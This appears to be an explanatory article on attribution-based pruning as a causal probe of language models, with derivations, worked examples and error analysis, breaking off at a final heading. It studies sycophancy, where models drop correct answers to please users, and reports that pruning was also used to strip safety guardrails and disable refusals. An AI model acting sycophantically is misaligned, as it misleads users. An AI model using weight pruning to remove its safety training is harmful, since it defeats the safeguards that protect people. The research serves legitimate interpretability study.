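# Attribution-based pruning as a causal probe of language models

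## What it means to probe a model by deleting weights

Attribution-based pruning is a way to find which parts of a language model a behaviour depends on. A researcher estimates how much removing each of the model's billions of weights, the numbers that make it up, would weaken the behaviour. The researcher then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero and tests what the altered model can no longer do. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, applied this technique to sycophancy, here the tendency to drop a correct answer because the user favours a wrong one. They zeroed 1,000 weights in each of two open models, roughly one in ten million. Afterwards the models gave way to users' wrong suggestions less often, while their scores on reading, factual recall and programming changed little.

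### Weights, loss and gradient

A weight is a single number inside the model whose value comes from training. Weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables, and the model computes by multiplying lists of numbers by these tables. The lists are its activations, and they differ from one input to the next, whereas the weights stay the same. If the list $x$ enters a matrix $W$, entry $i$ of the list that comes out is

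$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j .$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ therefore controls how strongly input $j$ feeds output $i$. Zeroing it removes one term from one sum and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. They process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own activations. Every block contains an attention component and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention carries information from one token position to another using four projections, each of which is a multiplication by a matrix. The query and key projections determine how much each position draws on the others, the value projection determines what it draws, and the output projection writes the result back. The MLP works on each position separately and, in the models that Shapira and colleagues studied, has three projections, called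 gate, up and down. Their procedure can prune weights only in the matrices of these seven projections in each block.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a given response. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the response:

$$\ell(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x).$$

Suppose the response $y$ is the option letter B. The loss is about 0.69 if the model gives B a probability of 50%, and about 3.0 if that probability is 5%. The definition applies whether or not $y$ is a good answer. When $y$ is a sycophantic answer, a higher loss means that the model has become less likely to produce it, so the experimenter wants the loss to go up.

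The gradient measures how fast the loss rises or falls for a small increase in each weight. One forward and one backward pass through the model compute it for every weight. Training uses the gradient to move the weights towards lower loss. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, usually more specialised set of examples, and typically changes a great many weights slightly. Pruning uses the gradient only to choose which weights to set to zero, and does not train the remaining weights.

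### The procedure in five steps

The current form of the method is Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP). *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to study how models produce harmful text. The sycophancy experiment used it as follows.

1. Collect examples. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that both models answered correctly and added a user who either endorsed a wrong option or doubted the right one. They kept 512 cases per model in which the model gave way. These form the pruning set, the examples of the target behaviour. Another 512 examples, half of them general instructions and half plain factual questions, form the preservation set: examples of abilities that should survive.
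2. Score the weights. For every eligible weight they computed the first-order score, which is minus the weight times the gradient of the loss, and averaged it over the pruning set. The score estimates how much zeroing the weight would change the loss. A positive value means that the sycophantic response becomes less likely.
3. Protect. They computed the size of the same quantity, ignoring its sign, on the preservation set. The weights that came out highest there are the protected weights, and pruning passes over them.
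4. Zero. Among the remaining weights they took the 1,000 that ranked highest on the pruning set and set them all to zero at once. The figure of 1,000 is the pruning budget.
5. Measure. They ran the altered model on questions and phrasings that had played no part in the scoring, and on general benchmarks. For comparison they also zeroed 1,000 weights of similar size, drawn at random from the same matrices.

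The score is an approximation, sometimes a rough one, but Shapira and colleagues use it only to pick weights. They measure every effect they report by running the model with those weights set to zero, so a bad approximation cannot make sycophancy appear to fall when it hasn't. It would instead lead them to pick the wrong weights, and the behaviour would probably persist.

### Why change the model at all

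An easier way to look for the basis of a behaviour is to leave the model unchanged and search its activations for something that accompanies the behaviour. The usual tool is a probing classifier, a small program that learns to detect from the activations whether some property is present. (Researchers often call this classifier a "probe", but pruning is a probe in the older sense of disturbing something to see what happens.) *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, points out that a classifier can reach high accuracy by detecting something merely correlated with the property, as word frequency is correlated with part of speech. Even when the property is present in the activations, later layers may not use it.

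This can easily happen with sycophancy. If a user remarks that option C looks right, the activations will almost inevitably carry some trace of this, and models choose C more often than they would without the remark. A classifier could use that trace to predict sycophantic answers quite well, but its accuracy would not establish whether the model's answers depend on the trace.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) frames interpretability claims in terms of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which separates three kinds of question: whether A goes along with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether, in a particular case, B would have turned out differently had A been different. In the paper's example, the activations at some layer accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. Those activations may cause the refusal,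 or an earlier layer may encode another concept that influences both the activations and the refusal, in which case altering the activations might do nothing. More observations of the same sort can't distinguish between these explanations, but replacing the activations and measuring the refusal rate can.

Language models suit this kind of experiment because a researcher can copy one exactly, change 1,000 weights in the copy, and give both versions the same prompts. If both versions always choose their most probable next token, chance plays no part, and any difference in their answers comes from the changed weights. This supports a causal claim much more strongly than a correlation across prompts does.

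According to Joshi and colleagues, an intervention that changes the refusal rate supports only the claim that intervening at that place changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the place is *the* refusal mechanism, or guarantee the same effect with novel jailbreaks (prompts or other techniques for getting round a model's safety training). They also cite cases in which an ablation, the removal of a component, suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit it had identified proved brittle on other data. These limits also apply to pruning results.

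### Zeroing weights compared with patching activations

The most common causal experiment on language models changes activations but not weights. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for explaining such methods to non-experts, illustrates activation patching with three runs of a model. The first run completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The second completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run uses the Colosseum prompt, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and one token position with the corresponding activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

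Here the experimenter has to supply a position at which to intervene and a counterfactual activation to put there, which is the value the activation would have had on a different input. Both are easy to find for landmarks. The harmfulness of a three-paragraph reply to a dangerous request has no single position, and it is far from obvious which other prompt should count as the request's counterpart. Positions are hard to handle even on more regular tasks. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) observed that existing methods for finding circuits (small subsets of a model's components that carry out a task) treated a component as equally relevant at every position. To distinguish positions across examples of different lengths, they had to define a schema that marks which stretches of text play the same part in each example. *The Weight of Silence*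 (2026), a study of chess reasoning in language models, adds that the choice of what to corrupt, what to replace it with and what to measure can change the conclusion even when the model and dataset are fixed.

Zeroing a weight doesn't require choosing a token position or a counterpart prompt. It permanently removes the term $W_{ij}x_j$ from the sum above, at every token position and for every prompt. Orgad and colleagues say the advantage of B-TAP over patching-based methods is that one can test the effect of the removal on any input. The size of the effect can vary. Removing the term changes little where $x_j$ is close to zero, which is one way a permanent change to the model can impair one behaviour and hardly affect another.

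Zeroing gives less control than patching over which information is removed. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note that activations on the Colosseum prompt hold many pieces of information at once: that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Overwriting them with activations from an Italian version of the sentence isolates the language, while using activations from a sentence about the Louvre isolates the landmark. Setting the activations to zero disturbs the model if they matter for *any* of these things. They add that patching tends to keep the model closer to its normal range of operation. Both concerns also apply to weights, though the second is presumably milder when only one weight in ten million is removed. A weight that supports sycophantic answers may also support several other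 abilities, and zeroing it removes its contribution to all of them. B-TAP can't switch off just one of a weight's uses, so it can only avoid weights whose other uses show up on the preservation set and then test for the remaining damage.

Like patching, pruning depends on the chosen examples. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results are evidence only about the prompts used. In pruning, the examples determine which weights are removed, but the result is a complete model that can be tested on very different material. When the behaviour being studied is a whole response rather than the next word, this advantage seems to justify some loss of precision.

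### From compression to probing

The arithmetic behind this dates to 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit (an artificial neuron) as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Computing this exactly would have taken a pass through the training data for every unit, so they approximated it with a derivative. They removed the *least* relevant units. One of their test networks had four binary inputs, A to D, and learned to switch on when A and B were both on or, as an exception, when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit came to handle the rule, with an average relevance of 1.49, and another the exception, with an average of 0.17. Removing the exception unit would leave a network that follows a simple rule and gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right. Mozer and Smolensky wanted networks that learned faster and generalised better,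 but they also wanted to understand what a network was doing. They noted that the same procedure could work on single connections.

Compression became the main use. Some later methods added second derivatives to the estimate, which took much more computation. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, went back to first derivatives and scored every connection of an image classifier before training, using a single batch of about a hundred examples. They kept the connections with the largest scores, deleted the rest, and trained what was left. Their score ignores the sign of the derivative because training can use a connection with a large effect in either direction. B-TAP uses the same score but restores the sign for the pruning set, to avoid cutting weights whose removal would make the target behaviour more likely.

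By 2024 researchers had reversed the selection and were deleting the parts of a model that mattered most for an unwanted ability. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) tried to remove the ability to write code while keeping general language ability. They pruned whole neurons and used no gradients, scoring each neuron by its mean absolute activation on code divided by its mean absolute activation on general text. At each of 50 steps they deleted 2% of the neurons in the MLP layers and rescored the rest. In the OPT model with 6.7 billion weights, reducing accuracy on code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on general text by 5%, and reducing it by about 80% reduced accuracy on general text by 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming than programming was from ordinary prose. In the same year Wei and colleagues pruned individual weights to remove safety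 guardrails.

Orgad and colleagues say that nobody had systematically used pruning to study mechanisms before B-TAP. This is fair if the stress falls on "systematically", since Mozer and Smolensky had that aim in 1988, and Pochinkov and Schoots list learning how abilities are interconnected as a secondary goal. Mozer and Smolensky hoped to understand a network from what remained after trimming. In 2026, researchers using B-TAP looked instead at which abilities were lost together, such as whether a model that has lost the weights selected on requests for malware also becomes worse at producing hate speech. The cuts that weakened harmful responses and sycophancy removed at most about a thousandth of one percent of the model.

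## How the gradient estimates the effect of zeroing a weight

The direct way to measure a weight's contribution is to set it to zero, run the model on the examples again, and see how much the loss changes. As Lee and colleagues point out, doing this for each of $m$ weights takes $m+1$ forward passes over the examples, one with the model intact and one for each weight. This is infeasible for a model with eight billion weights, so the first-order score instead estimates all these changes from the gradient.

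### Deriving the score

Hold every weight fixed except one, $w$, and treat the loss on a single example as a function $\ell(w)$ of that weight alone. A Taylor expansion describes what happens to the loss after a step of size $\delta$:

$$\ell(w+\delta) = \ell(w) + \delta\,\ell'(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2\,\ell''(w) + \dots$$

The derivative $\ell'(w)$ is this weight's entry in the gradient. Zeroing moves the weight from $w$ to 0, which is a step of $\delta = -w$. Substituting this step and dropping everything after the first derivative gives

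$$\ell(0) - \ell(w) \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

The right-hand side is the first-order score. It estimates the change in loss by following the tangent line at $w$ back to zero, so it is exact if the loss is linear between $w$ and zero, and any error comes from curvature. A large weight scores close to zero if the loss is flat around it. A tiny weight also scores close to zero if the slope is moderate, because zeroing it changes it very little.

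Suppose a toy model with one weight gives a certain response the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, so the loss on that response is $\log(1+e^{-w})$. At $w = 0.2$, the probability is 0.550, the loss is 0.598 and the gradient is −0.450. The score is $-0.2 \times (-0.450) = 0.090$. Setting the weight to zero lowers the probability to 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.095 to 0.693. The score underestimates this change by about 5% because the slope gets steeper as the weight approaches zero.

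In a language model, the weight $W_{ij}$ meets a different input $x_{t,j}$ at each token position $t$, and the gradient adds up the effects at all of them:

$$-W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = -\sum_t \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y_{t,i}}\,W_{ij}\,x_{t,j}.$$

Zeroing $W_{ij}$ removes the term $W_{ij}x_{t,j}$ from output $i$ at position $t$. The derivative that multiplies this term measures how sensitive the loss is to that output. A weight therefore gets a high score when it contributes a lot to outputs on which the response depends.

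Although training pushes the gradient towards zero, the scores in a finished model need not be close to zero. *MoreauPruner* (2024) cites the argument that the examples used for pruning lie outside the training data, where the gradient isn't zero. This argument is even stronger for targeted pruning, because training at best flattens the average loss over a huge mixture of text, and a few hundred sycophantic or harmful replies are nothing like that mixture. By contrast, *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) drops the first-derivative term from one of its derivations, roughly because training pushes the gradient towards zero, and keeps the second derivative.

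### What the sign means

A weight with a positive score supports the response, since zeroing it should make the response less likely. Zeroing a weight with a negative score should make the response more likely.

The sign of a score applies only to the response it was computed for. If the toy model has only one alternative response, with probability $1-p$, the same weight scores −0.110 on that response, and the true change is −0.105. The sign of the weight doesn't determine the sign of the score, since a negative weight with a negative input adds to the output just as a positive weight with a positive input does.

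Orgad and colleagues used both signs of the score. They zeroed the weights that support harmful responses. They also disabled refusals by zeroing the weights that suppress harmful responses, which made their models more harmful. Their first attempt to disable refusals scored weights on the refusals themselves and did not remove refusal properly. An earlier method with unsigned scores had a similar effect on behaviour but removed about 2,600 times as many weights.

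The papers use different sign conventions. Shapira and colleagues write the score as $-w\,\partial\ell/\partial w$, the form derived above. Orgad and colleagues write $W_{ij}\cdot\nabla_{W_{ij}}\mathcal{L}$ without the minus, so in their paper a negative number marks a weight that supports harmful responses. A reader who used their formula and zeroed the weights with the highest values would make the model more harmful. Lee and colleagues also start from the opposite sign to Shapira and colleagues, because they define a connection's effect as the loss with it minus the loss without it, but they then take the absolute value, so the sign doesn't matter.

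### Averaging over examples

A pruning set contains hundreds of examples, and a weight gets a different score on each. Suppose a weight scores 0.03, −0.03 and 0 on three examples. The signed mean is 0, while the mean of the absolute values is 0.02. The weight affects two of the three responses, but in opposite directions, so zeroing it should not weaken the behaviour overall. B-TAP uses the signed mean on the pruning set, where this weight would therefore score 0. It uses the mean of the absolute values on the preservation set, because a change in either direction is undesirable there, so the same three scores would give 0.02.

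The score also depends on whether the absolute value is taken before or after averaging over examples. Both versions are called SNIP, so two papers can report SNIP scores and rank the same weights differently. Lee and colleagues differentiate the loss of a whole batch and then take the absolute value, which gives 0 for the weight above. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) takes the absolute value on each example and then averages, which gives 0.02.

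The signed mean is easy to compute because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. With $\ell_k$ for the loss on example $k$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(-w\,\frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial w}\right) = -w\,\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ell_k\right).$$

A single gradient of the average loss is enough to estimate the effect of zeroing each weight. Every example still has to pass through the model, but the software can process them in batches and add up their gradients.

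This shortcut fails for the mean of absolute values. If the weight in the example is 0.1, its gradients on the three examples are −0.3, 0.3 and 0, which average 0. The absolute scores average 0.02, which can't be calculated from the average gradient. The researcher therefore needs a separate gradient for every example, or 512 gradients for the preservation set in the sycophancy experiment. Each gradient can be discarded once its absolute values are added to a running total, so memory need not grow with the number of examples, but the process is slower than ordinary batch processing.

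### Which text the score depends on

The loss is a sum with one term for each response token and none for the prompt tokens. The prompt still affects the scores because attention carries information from the prompt to the response, and the sum over positions $t$ in the formula for $W_{ij}$ includes the prompt's positions. A weight that helps process the user's remark "I believe the answer is C" can therefore score high on a sycophantic answer.

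Researchers also have to decide how much of the response to score. To find the weights behind refusals, Wei and colleagues prepared one dataset with the full refusals and another with only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry", because the opening strongly influences what comes after it. Scores from the opening alone should favour weights involved in deciding to refuse over weights involved in writing the explanation. In the sycophancy experiment there is little to decide, because the whole response is one option letter. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, found that responses of varying length made their pruning worse and settled on a fixed 50 tokens. Their score uses no gradients, but a summed loss has a similar problem, since a reply with ten times as many tokens contributes ten times as many terms.

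Some tokens in a response affect the gradient more than others. Before it computes probabilities, the model assigns each possible token a number called a logit. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is that token's probability. (In the toy model, $w$ is the logit, and the gradient of −0.450 is $-(1-0.550)$.) The derivative is therefore small for a token that the model was 99% sure of and large for an improbable one.

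The source of the responses therefore matters. If the harmful replies came from a person or another model, some of the strongest signals would come from phrasing that the target model would never produce, and the scores would partly reflect style. Orgad and colleagues generated the harmful responses with a copy of each target model in which they had disabled refusal. Models without instruction training don't reliably follow requests, so for those they copied the first ten tokens from the jailbroken instruction-trained version's response and let the model continue. The sycophantic answers in Shapira and colleagues' pruning set also came from the target model. Si and colleagues likewise collected responses from the model they meant to prune, because a prompt that a public dataset labels unsafe may not draw an unsafe reply from that model.

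The practice is looser for the preservation set. Both B-TAP papers use the reference answers that come with Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses. For the factual questions in the sycophancy experiment, the scored response is the correct option letter, which is also the model's answer.

Chat models normally receive their input inside a template, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and they perform best that way. Orgad and colleagues nevertheless found it "substantially more effective" to leave the template out when computing scores on both sets, and to feed the model raw text as in pretraining. They hypothesize that with the template present, the procedure picks out weights that process the template's structure instead of those that generate harmful content. This is plausible but doesn't quite explain the result. If both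 sets contain the same markers, weights that handle them should also score high on the preservation set, and B-TAP would protect many of them. They might then displace weights that other abilities need from the protected group, which would also worsen the result. A failed attempt at targeted pruning may therefore be due to the formatting of the examples.

### Other ways to score a weight

Researchers use several other scores, most of them developed for compression, where the aim is to find weights that hardly matter. In the table, $\bar\ell$ is the loss averaged over the examples, $X_j$ is the list of values that input $j$ takes across all token positions, and $R_i$ is the share of the model's output already credited to output $i$ of the matrix.

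| Score | Formula for one weight | Sign | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order score, signed mean | $-W_{ij}\,\partial\bar\ell/\partial W_{ij}$ | kept | forward and backward pass, in batches |
| SNIP, original form | $\lvert W_{ij}\,\partial\bar\ell/\partial W_{ij}\rvert$ divided by its sum over all weights | lost | forward and backward pass, in batches |
| SNIP, absolute value per example | mean of $\lvert W_{ij}\,\partial\ell_k/\partial W_{ij}\rvert$ | lost | forward and backward pass for each example |
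| Squared Taylor score | $(W_{ij}\,\partial\ell/\partial W_{ij})^2$, averaged over batches | lost | forward and backward pass for each batch |
| Magnitude | $\lvert W_{ij}\rvert$ | lost | none |
| Wanda | $\lvert W_{ij}\rvert\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ | lost | forward pass only |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | $(W_{ij}x_j/y_i)\,R_i$ | kept | forward pass and a modified backward pass |

In SNIP, Lee and colleagues derive the product of weight and gradient differently. They attach a switch $c_j$ to every connection, so that the network uses $c_jw_j$ in place of $w_j$, and differentiate the loss with respect to the switch while it is on, at $c_j = 1$. Since the switch and weight occur only as a product, the result is $w_j\,\partial L/\partial w_j$. Dividing by the total over all weights changes the scale but not the ranking. The derivation also applies to activations, and *Pruning for Feature-Preserving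 Circuits in CNNs* (2022) notes that an activation times its gradient estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero.

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, squared the product to find the least important parts of image classifiers and remove them. They objected to an older method's assumption that removal can only increase the loss. Some removals decrease it, and squaring treats both kinds as important. For one example, the squared score ranks weights exactly as the absolute value does. Over several examples the rankings can differ, because squaring favours weights that matter a great deal to a few examples. A weight with scores of 0.03, −0.03 and 0 has a mean absolute value of 0.02 and a mean square of 0.0006. A weight with scores of 0.05, 0 and 0 has a smaller mean absolute value, about 0.017, but a larger mean square, about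 0.0008.

A weight's magnitude doesn't depend on data, so it is the same whether one is studying sycophancy or arithmetic and can't single out either behaviour. Magnitude can mislead even for compression, as Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. Suppose an output is the sum $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with weights of 0.1 and 0.5 and inputs of 20 and 1. Magnitude pruning would remove the smaller weight, even though it contributes 2 to the output and the larger one contributes only 0.5. Such differences in input scale are common in large language models, where a few activations are around 100 times as large as typical ones.

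Their remedy, Wanda, multiplies the size of the weight by the norm of its input (the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over all tokens). If only one weight is removed, this product exactly equals the size of the resulting change in the matrix's output across those tokens. When Sun and colleagues zeroed half the weights in the matrices of LLaMA-7B, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% when they chose the weights by magnitude, and to 54.2% when they used Wanda.

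Wanda leaves out the factor $\partial\ell/\partial y_{t,i}$, which links the matrix's output to the response. It can therefore give a high score to a weight that changes the output a lot but doesn't affect the behaviour, and it cannot separate weights that support a response from those that suppress it. Even in compression, according to *Wanda++* (2025), later work found gradients still useful and put them back into the score. Leaving them out saves computation and memory. A gradient contains as many numbers as the model has weights, and *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) counts computing and storing it as the main remaining burden of first-order methods.

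Si and colleagues adapted Wanda to find weights behind unsafe responses. They computed the Wanda score over response tokens only, once for unsafe and once for safe responses, and divided the unsafe score by the safe one. Pruning a Mistral model with seven billion weights took 18 gigabytes of memory, not much more than the weights occupy. With the more thorough of their two search strategies, unsafe responses fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, but refusals of harmless requests doubled from 23% to 46%. Si and colleagues removed at least 3% of the model's weights, thousands of times the share that B-TAP removes. The models and tests differ, so these results don't compare the scores directly, but one would expect such a gap if a score without a sign picks many weights that contribute little to the behaviour.

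A language model computes the probability of the first response token at the last position of the prompt. Restricting Wanda to response tokens, as Wei and colleagues also did, therefore excludes that computation. This matters little for a 50-token reply, but for a one-letter answer it would exclude the computation that a study of sycophancy is about, whereas the gradient includes it automatically.

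Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses a backward pass that sends back shares of the output instead of derivatives. Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*. Starting from the model's final output, the method divides the relevance of each intermediate output among the terms that make it up, in proportion to their size. In the example with contributions of 2 and 0.5, the weights receive 80% and 20% of the output's relevance. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues average these amounts over a set of examples to score each weight. To remove toxic responses, they compare the scores from toxic text with those from general text and prune the weights that score high on toxic text relative to general text.

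LRP is closely related to the first-order score. In a simple network that only computes weighted sums and sets negative ones to zero, with no bias terms, LRP's basic rule gives exactly the weight times the gradient of the output. Transformers also contain attention and normalisation, for which LRP needs special rules, and there the two scores differ. LRP measures a weight's share in producing the output, while the first-order score estimates how the loss would change if the weight were zero.

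## Where the first-order estimate goes wrong

The first-order score follows a tangent line, so it is wrong when the loss curves between a weight's current value and zero. It can also be wrong when researchers zero many weights at once, because each score estimates the effect of zeroing one weight while the others stay fixed. Functions of one or two weights are enough to show the main errors.

### Saturation

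In the toy model with one weight, the loss on the response is $\log(1+e^{-w})$. At $w = 0.2$, the score is 0.090 and the true change is 0.095. At $w = 2$, the model gives the response a probability of 0.881, and the score is 0.238, but zeroing the weight raises the loss by 0.566. At $w = 6$, the probability is 0.998, the score is 0.015 and the true change is 0.691. The loss is almost flat at $w = 6$ because the response is nearly certain, so the gradient there does not reflect how steep the loss becomes nearer zero. A ranking by score would put the weight of 6 below the weight of 0.2, although zeroing the larger weight raises the loss about seven times as much.

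When a language model is almost certain of a sycophantic option letter, its output is saturated in this way, and all the scores on that example shrink by roughly the same factor. The ranking of the weights on that example need not change, but the example contributes little to the average over the pruning set. The averaged scores therefore depend mostly on examples where the model only narrowly preferred the sycophantic answer.

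Saturation inside the model does more harm because it affects some weights and not others. An attention head uses the softmax function to divide its attention among token positions in shares that add up to 1. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and gives the user's remark a share of $1/(1+e^{-w})$. At $w = 6$ the share is 0.998. The tangent line predicts that zeroing $w$ will lower the share by 0.015, but it falls by 0.498. When a head is saturated like this, the weights in its query and key projections, which set the shares, get scores that are far too low. Weights in the value projection don't have this error.

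Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this error in trained models. They studied attribution patching, which applies the first-order estimate to activations. It predicts the result of activation patching by multiplying the difference between an activation's values on two prompts by the gradient. Its advantage is speed, since a model with 70 billion weights has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. They compared the estimates with real patching in Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights. On a pair of prompts asking for the countries of Barcelona and Beijing, the estimate ranked many important queries and keys much too low, and replacing many of these changed the attention shares a lot. Recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model removed most of these errors and took less compute than two extra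 forward passes. Doing the same for weights would take far more compute, because a query matrix can contain millions of them and each would need its own recalculation.

Kramár and colleagues also found errors from cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can partly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by a tenth, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, ten times too small. To reduce this error, they repeated the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaged the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, since the cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. Cancellation is presumably a smaller problem in pruning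 too, where researchers average over hundreds of examples.

Despite these errors, Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching identified the most important components with less compute than any alternative they tried. They expect gradients to work better for small components than for whole layers, because the effect of a small change is closer to linear. This gives some reason to trust the estimate for single weights, but less reason to trust it for zeroing a thousand of them together.

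### Hidden redundancy

Suppose the loss depends on two weights as

$$\ell(u,v) = (1-u)^2(1-v)^2,$$

and both weights equal 1. The loss is zero. If either weight goes to zero, the loss remains zero because the factor for the other weight is still zero. Zeroing both raises it to 1. Something similar could happen in a language model if two attention heads both copied the option that the user favours, and either copy was enough to settle the answer.

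Both scores are zero in this example, and so is the true effect of zeroing either weight alone. Even zeroing every weight separately would miss both of them. Second derivatives don't help, because at $u = v = 1$ they are all zero, including the mixed one. The lowest-order nonzero derivative is of fourth order.

Finding every such case would require testing combinations. Arora, Acharya and colleagues note in *Matryoshka Attribution* (2026) that a complete causal account of $n$ components takes $2^n$ forward passes, or about a million for 20 components. Trained models also have a less rigid form of redundancy, in which later components change their behaviour to compensate when the experimenter patches an earlier one. In both cases, a weight may play a part in a behaviour even though removing it has no effect.

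### Double counting

The opposite error occurs when two weights lie one after the other on the same path, so the signal must pass through both. Suppose the loss is $-uv$, with both weights again equal to 1. (A real loss can't be negative, but adding a constant wouldn't change the differences.) Each weight has a score of 1, which is exactly right because zeroing either one alone raises the loss from −1 to 0. The two scores add up to 2, but zeroing both weights raises the loss by only 1, because the first cut already blocks the path.

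In targeted pruning, this error wastes some of the cuts. If many of the 1,000 selected weights lie on one path, the later cuts have little effect, while slightly lower-scoring weights on a second path stay in place. The sum of the scores is then much larger than the measured effect.

### The second-order terms

A Taylor expansion for a whole set of weights separates these errors. Write $S(w)$ for the first-order score averaged over the pruning set, and $H$ for the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. Entry $H_{ww}$ measures how the loss curves as $w$ changes, and $H_{wv}$ measures how a change in $v$ alters the slope in $w$. Shapira and colleagues expand the change in loss from zeroing a set $A$ as

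$$\Delta L = \sum_{w\in A} S(w) + \frac12\sum_{w\in A} w^2 H_{ww} + \frac12\sum_{\substack{w,v\in A\\ w\neq v}} wv\,H_{wv} + R,$$

where $R$ contains all the terms of third and higher order. The first sum is the prediction that the ranking relies on. The second adds each weight's own curvature, from the diagonal of the Hessian, and the third adds the interactions between pairs, from its off-diagonal entries.

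For the loss $-uv$, the first-order scores sum to 2, the diagonal terms are zero and the off-diagonal terms contribute −1, so the second-order expansion gives the correct total of 1. It is exact here only because the path has two weights. With three weights on one path and a loss of $-abc$, the scores sum to 3 and the pairwise terms contribute −3, so the expansion predicts no change, but the true change is again 1. For the saturated weight at $w = 6$, the diagonal term raises the estimate only from 0.015 to 0.059, far below the true change of 0.691.

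Shapira and colleagues argue that the terms omitted from the first-order estimate may not be negligible even when researchers remove only 1,000 weights out of billions, because the loss may curve sharply in exactly those weights. Curvature that is the same in every direction doesn't guarantee that the terms are negligible either, because sparse directions then curve as much as any others. Sparsity helps most when the strong curvature lies in a few directions, each spread over a great many weights.

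Suppose a model has seven billion weights, the 1,000 selected weights all equal 1, and the Hessian has a single curved direction of strength $\lambda$. If that direction is spread evenly over all seven billion weights, the second-order terms total about $0.00007\lambda$. If it is spread evenly over only the selected weights, the terms total $500\lambda$, the same as with uniform curvature, $H = \lambda I$. The 1,000 selected weights form 499,500 pairs, and we would expect them to interact more than randomly drawn weights because they score high for supporting the same behaviour.

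### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Compression researchers tried to account for curvature long before language models. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), LeCun, Denker and Solla used second derivatives to estimate how much removing each weight would increase the loss, then ranked the weights by that estimate. They assumed that training had brought the gradient to zero and kept only the diagonal of the Hessian. The estimate for weight $w_q$ is then $\tfrac12 w_q^2H_{qq}$, which ignores interactions between weights.

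Hassibi, Stork and Wolff restored the off-diagonal entries in 1993 with Optimal Brain Surgeon, and they also let the remaining weights change to make up for the loss of one. Xiong, Liu and colleagues, in *D2Prune*, set out the derivation. The aim is to find the change $\delta$ that minimises $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ while bringing $w_q$ to zero, so $\delta_q = -w_q$. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier gives

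$$\delta = -\frac{w_q}{(H^{-1})_{qq}}\,(H^{-1})_{:,q}, \qquad \Delta L = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,(H^{-1})_{qq}}.$$

If two weights both equal 1 and their Hessian has diagonal entries of 2 and off-diagonal entries of 1, Optimal Brain Damage predicts that removing the first weight raises the loss by 1. Optimal Brain Surgeon also increases the second weight to 1.5 and predicts a rise of 0.75.

This adjustment is useful for compression but not for a probe, because it reduces the damage the experimenter wants to see. Both methods also discard the first derivative, which targeted pruning uses to rank the weights. The full Hessian is also very large, with about $5\times10^{19}$ entries for a model with seven billion weights.

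Current methods avoid that last problem by working on one layer at a time and minimising the error in its output, for which the Hessian is small. One such method, SparseGPT, adjusts the remaining weights, while Wanda does not. Xiong and colleagues compared the two using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The intact LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.12. With half the weights zeroed, perplexity was 6.52 for SparseGPT and 6.44 for Wanda, so adjustment brought no benefit. With 70% zeroed, it was 29.62 for SparseGPT and 84.92 for Wanda. This suggests that interactions matter more as more weights are removed, which is mildly reassuring about cuts of one weight in ten million. The result may not carry over to B-TAP, however, because B-TAP removes some of the most influential weights, whereas compression removes the least influential.

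### A test on small transformers

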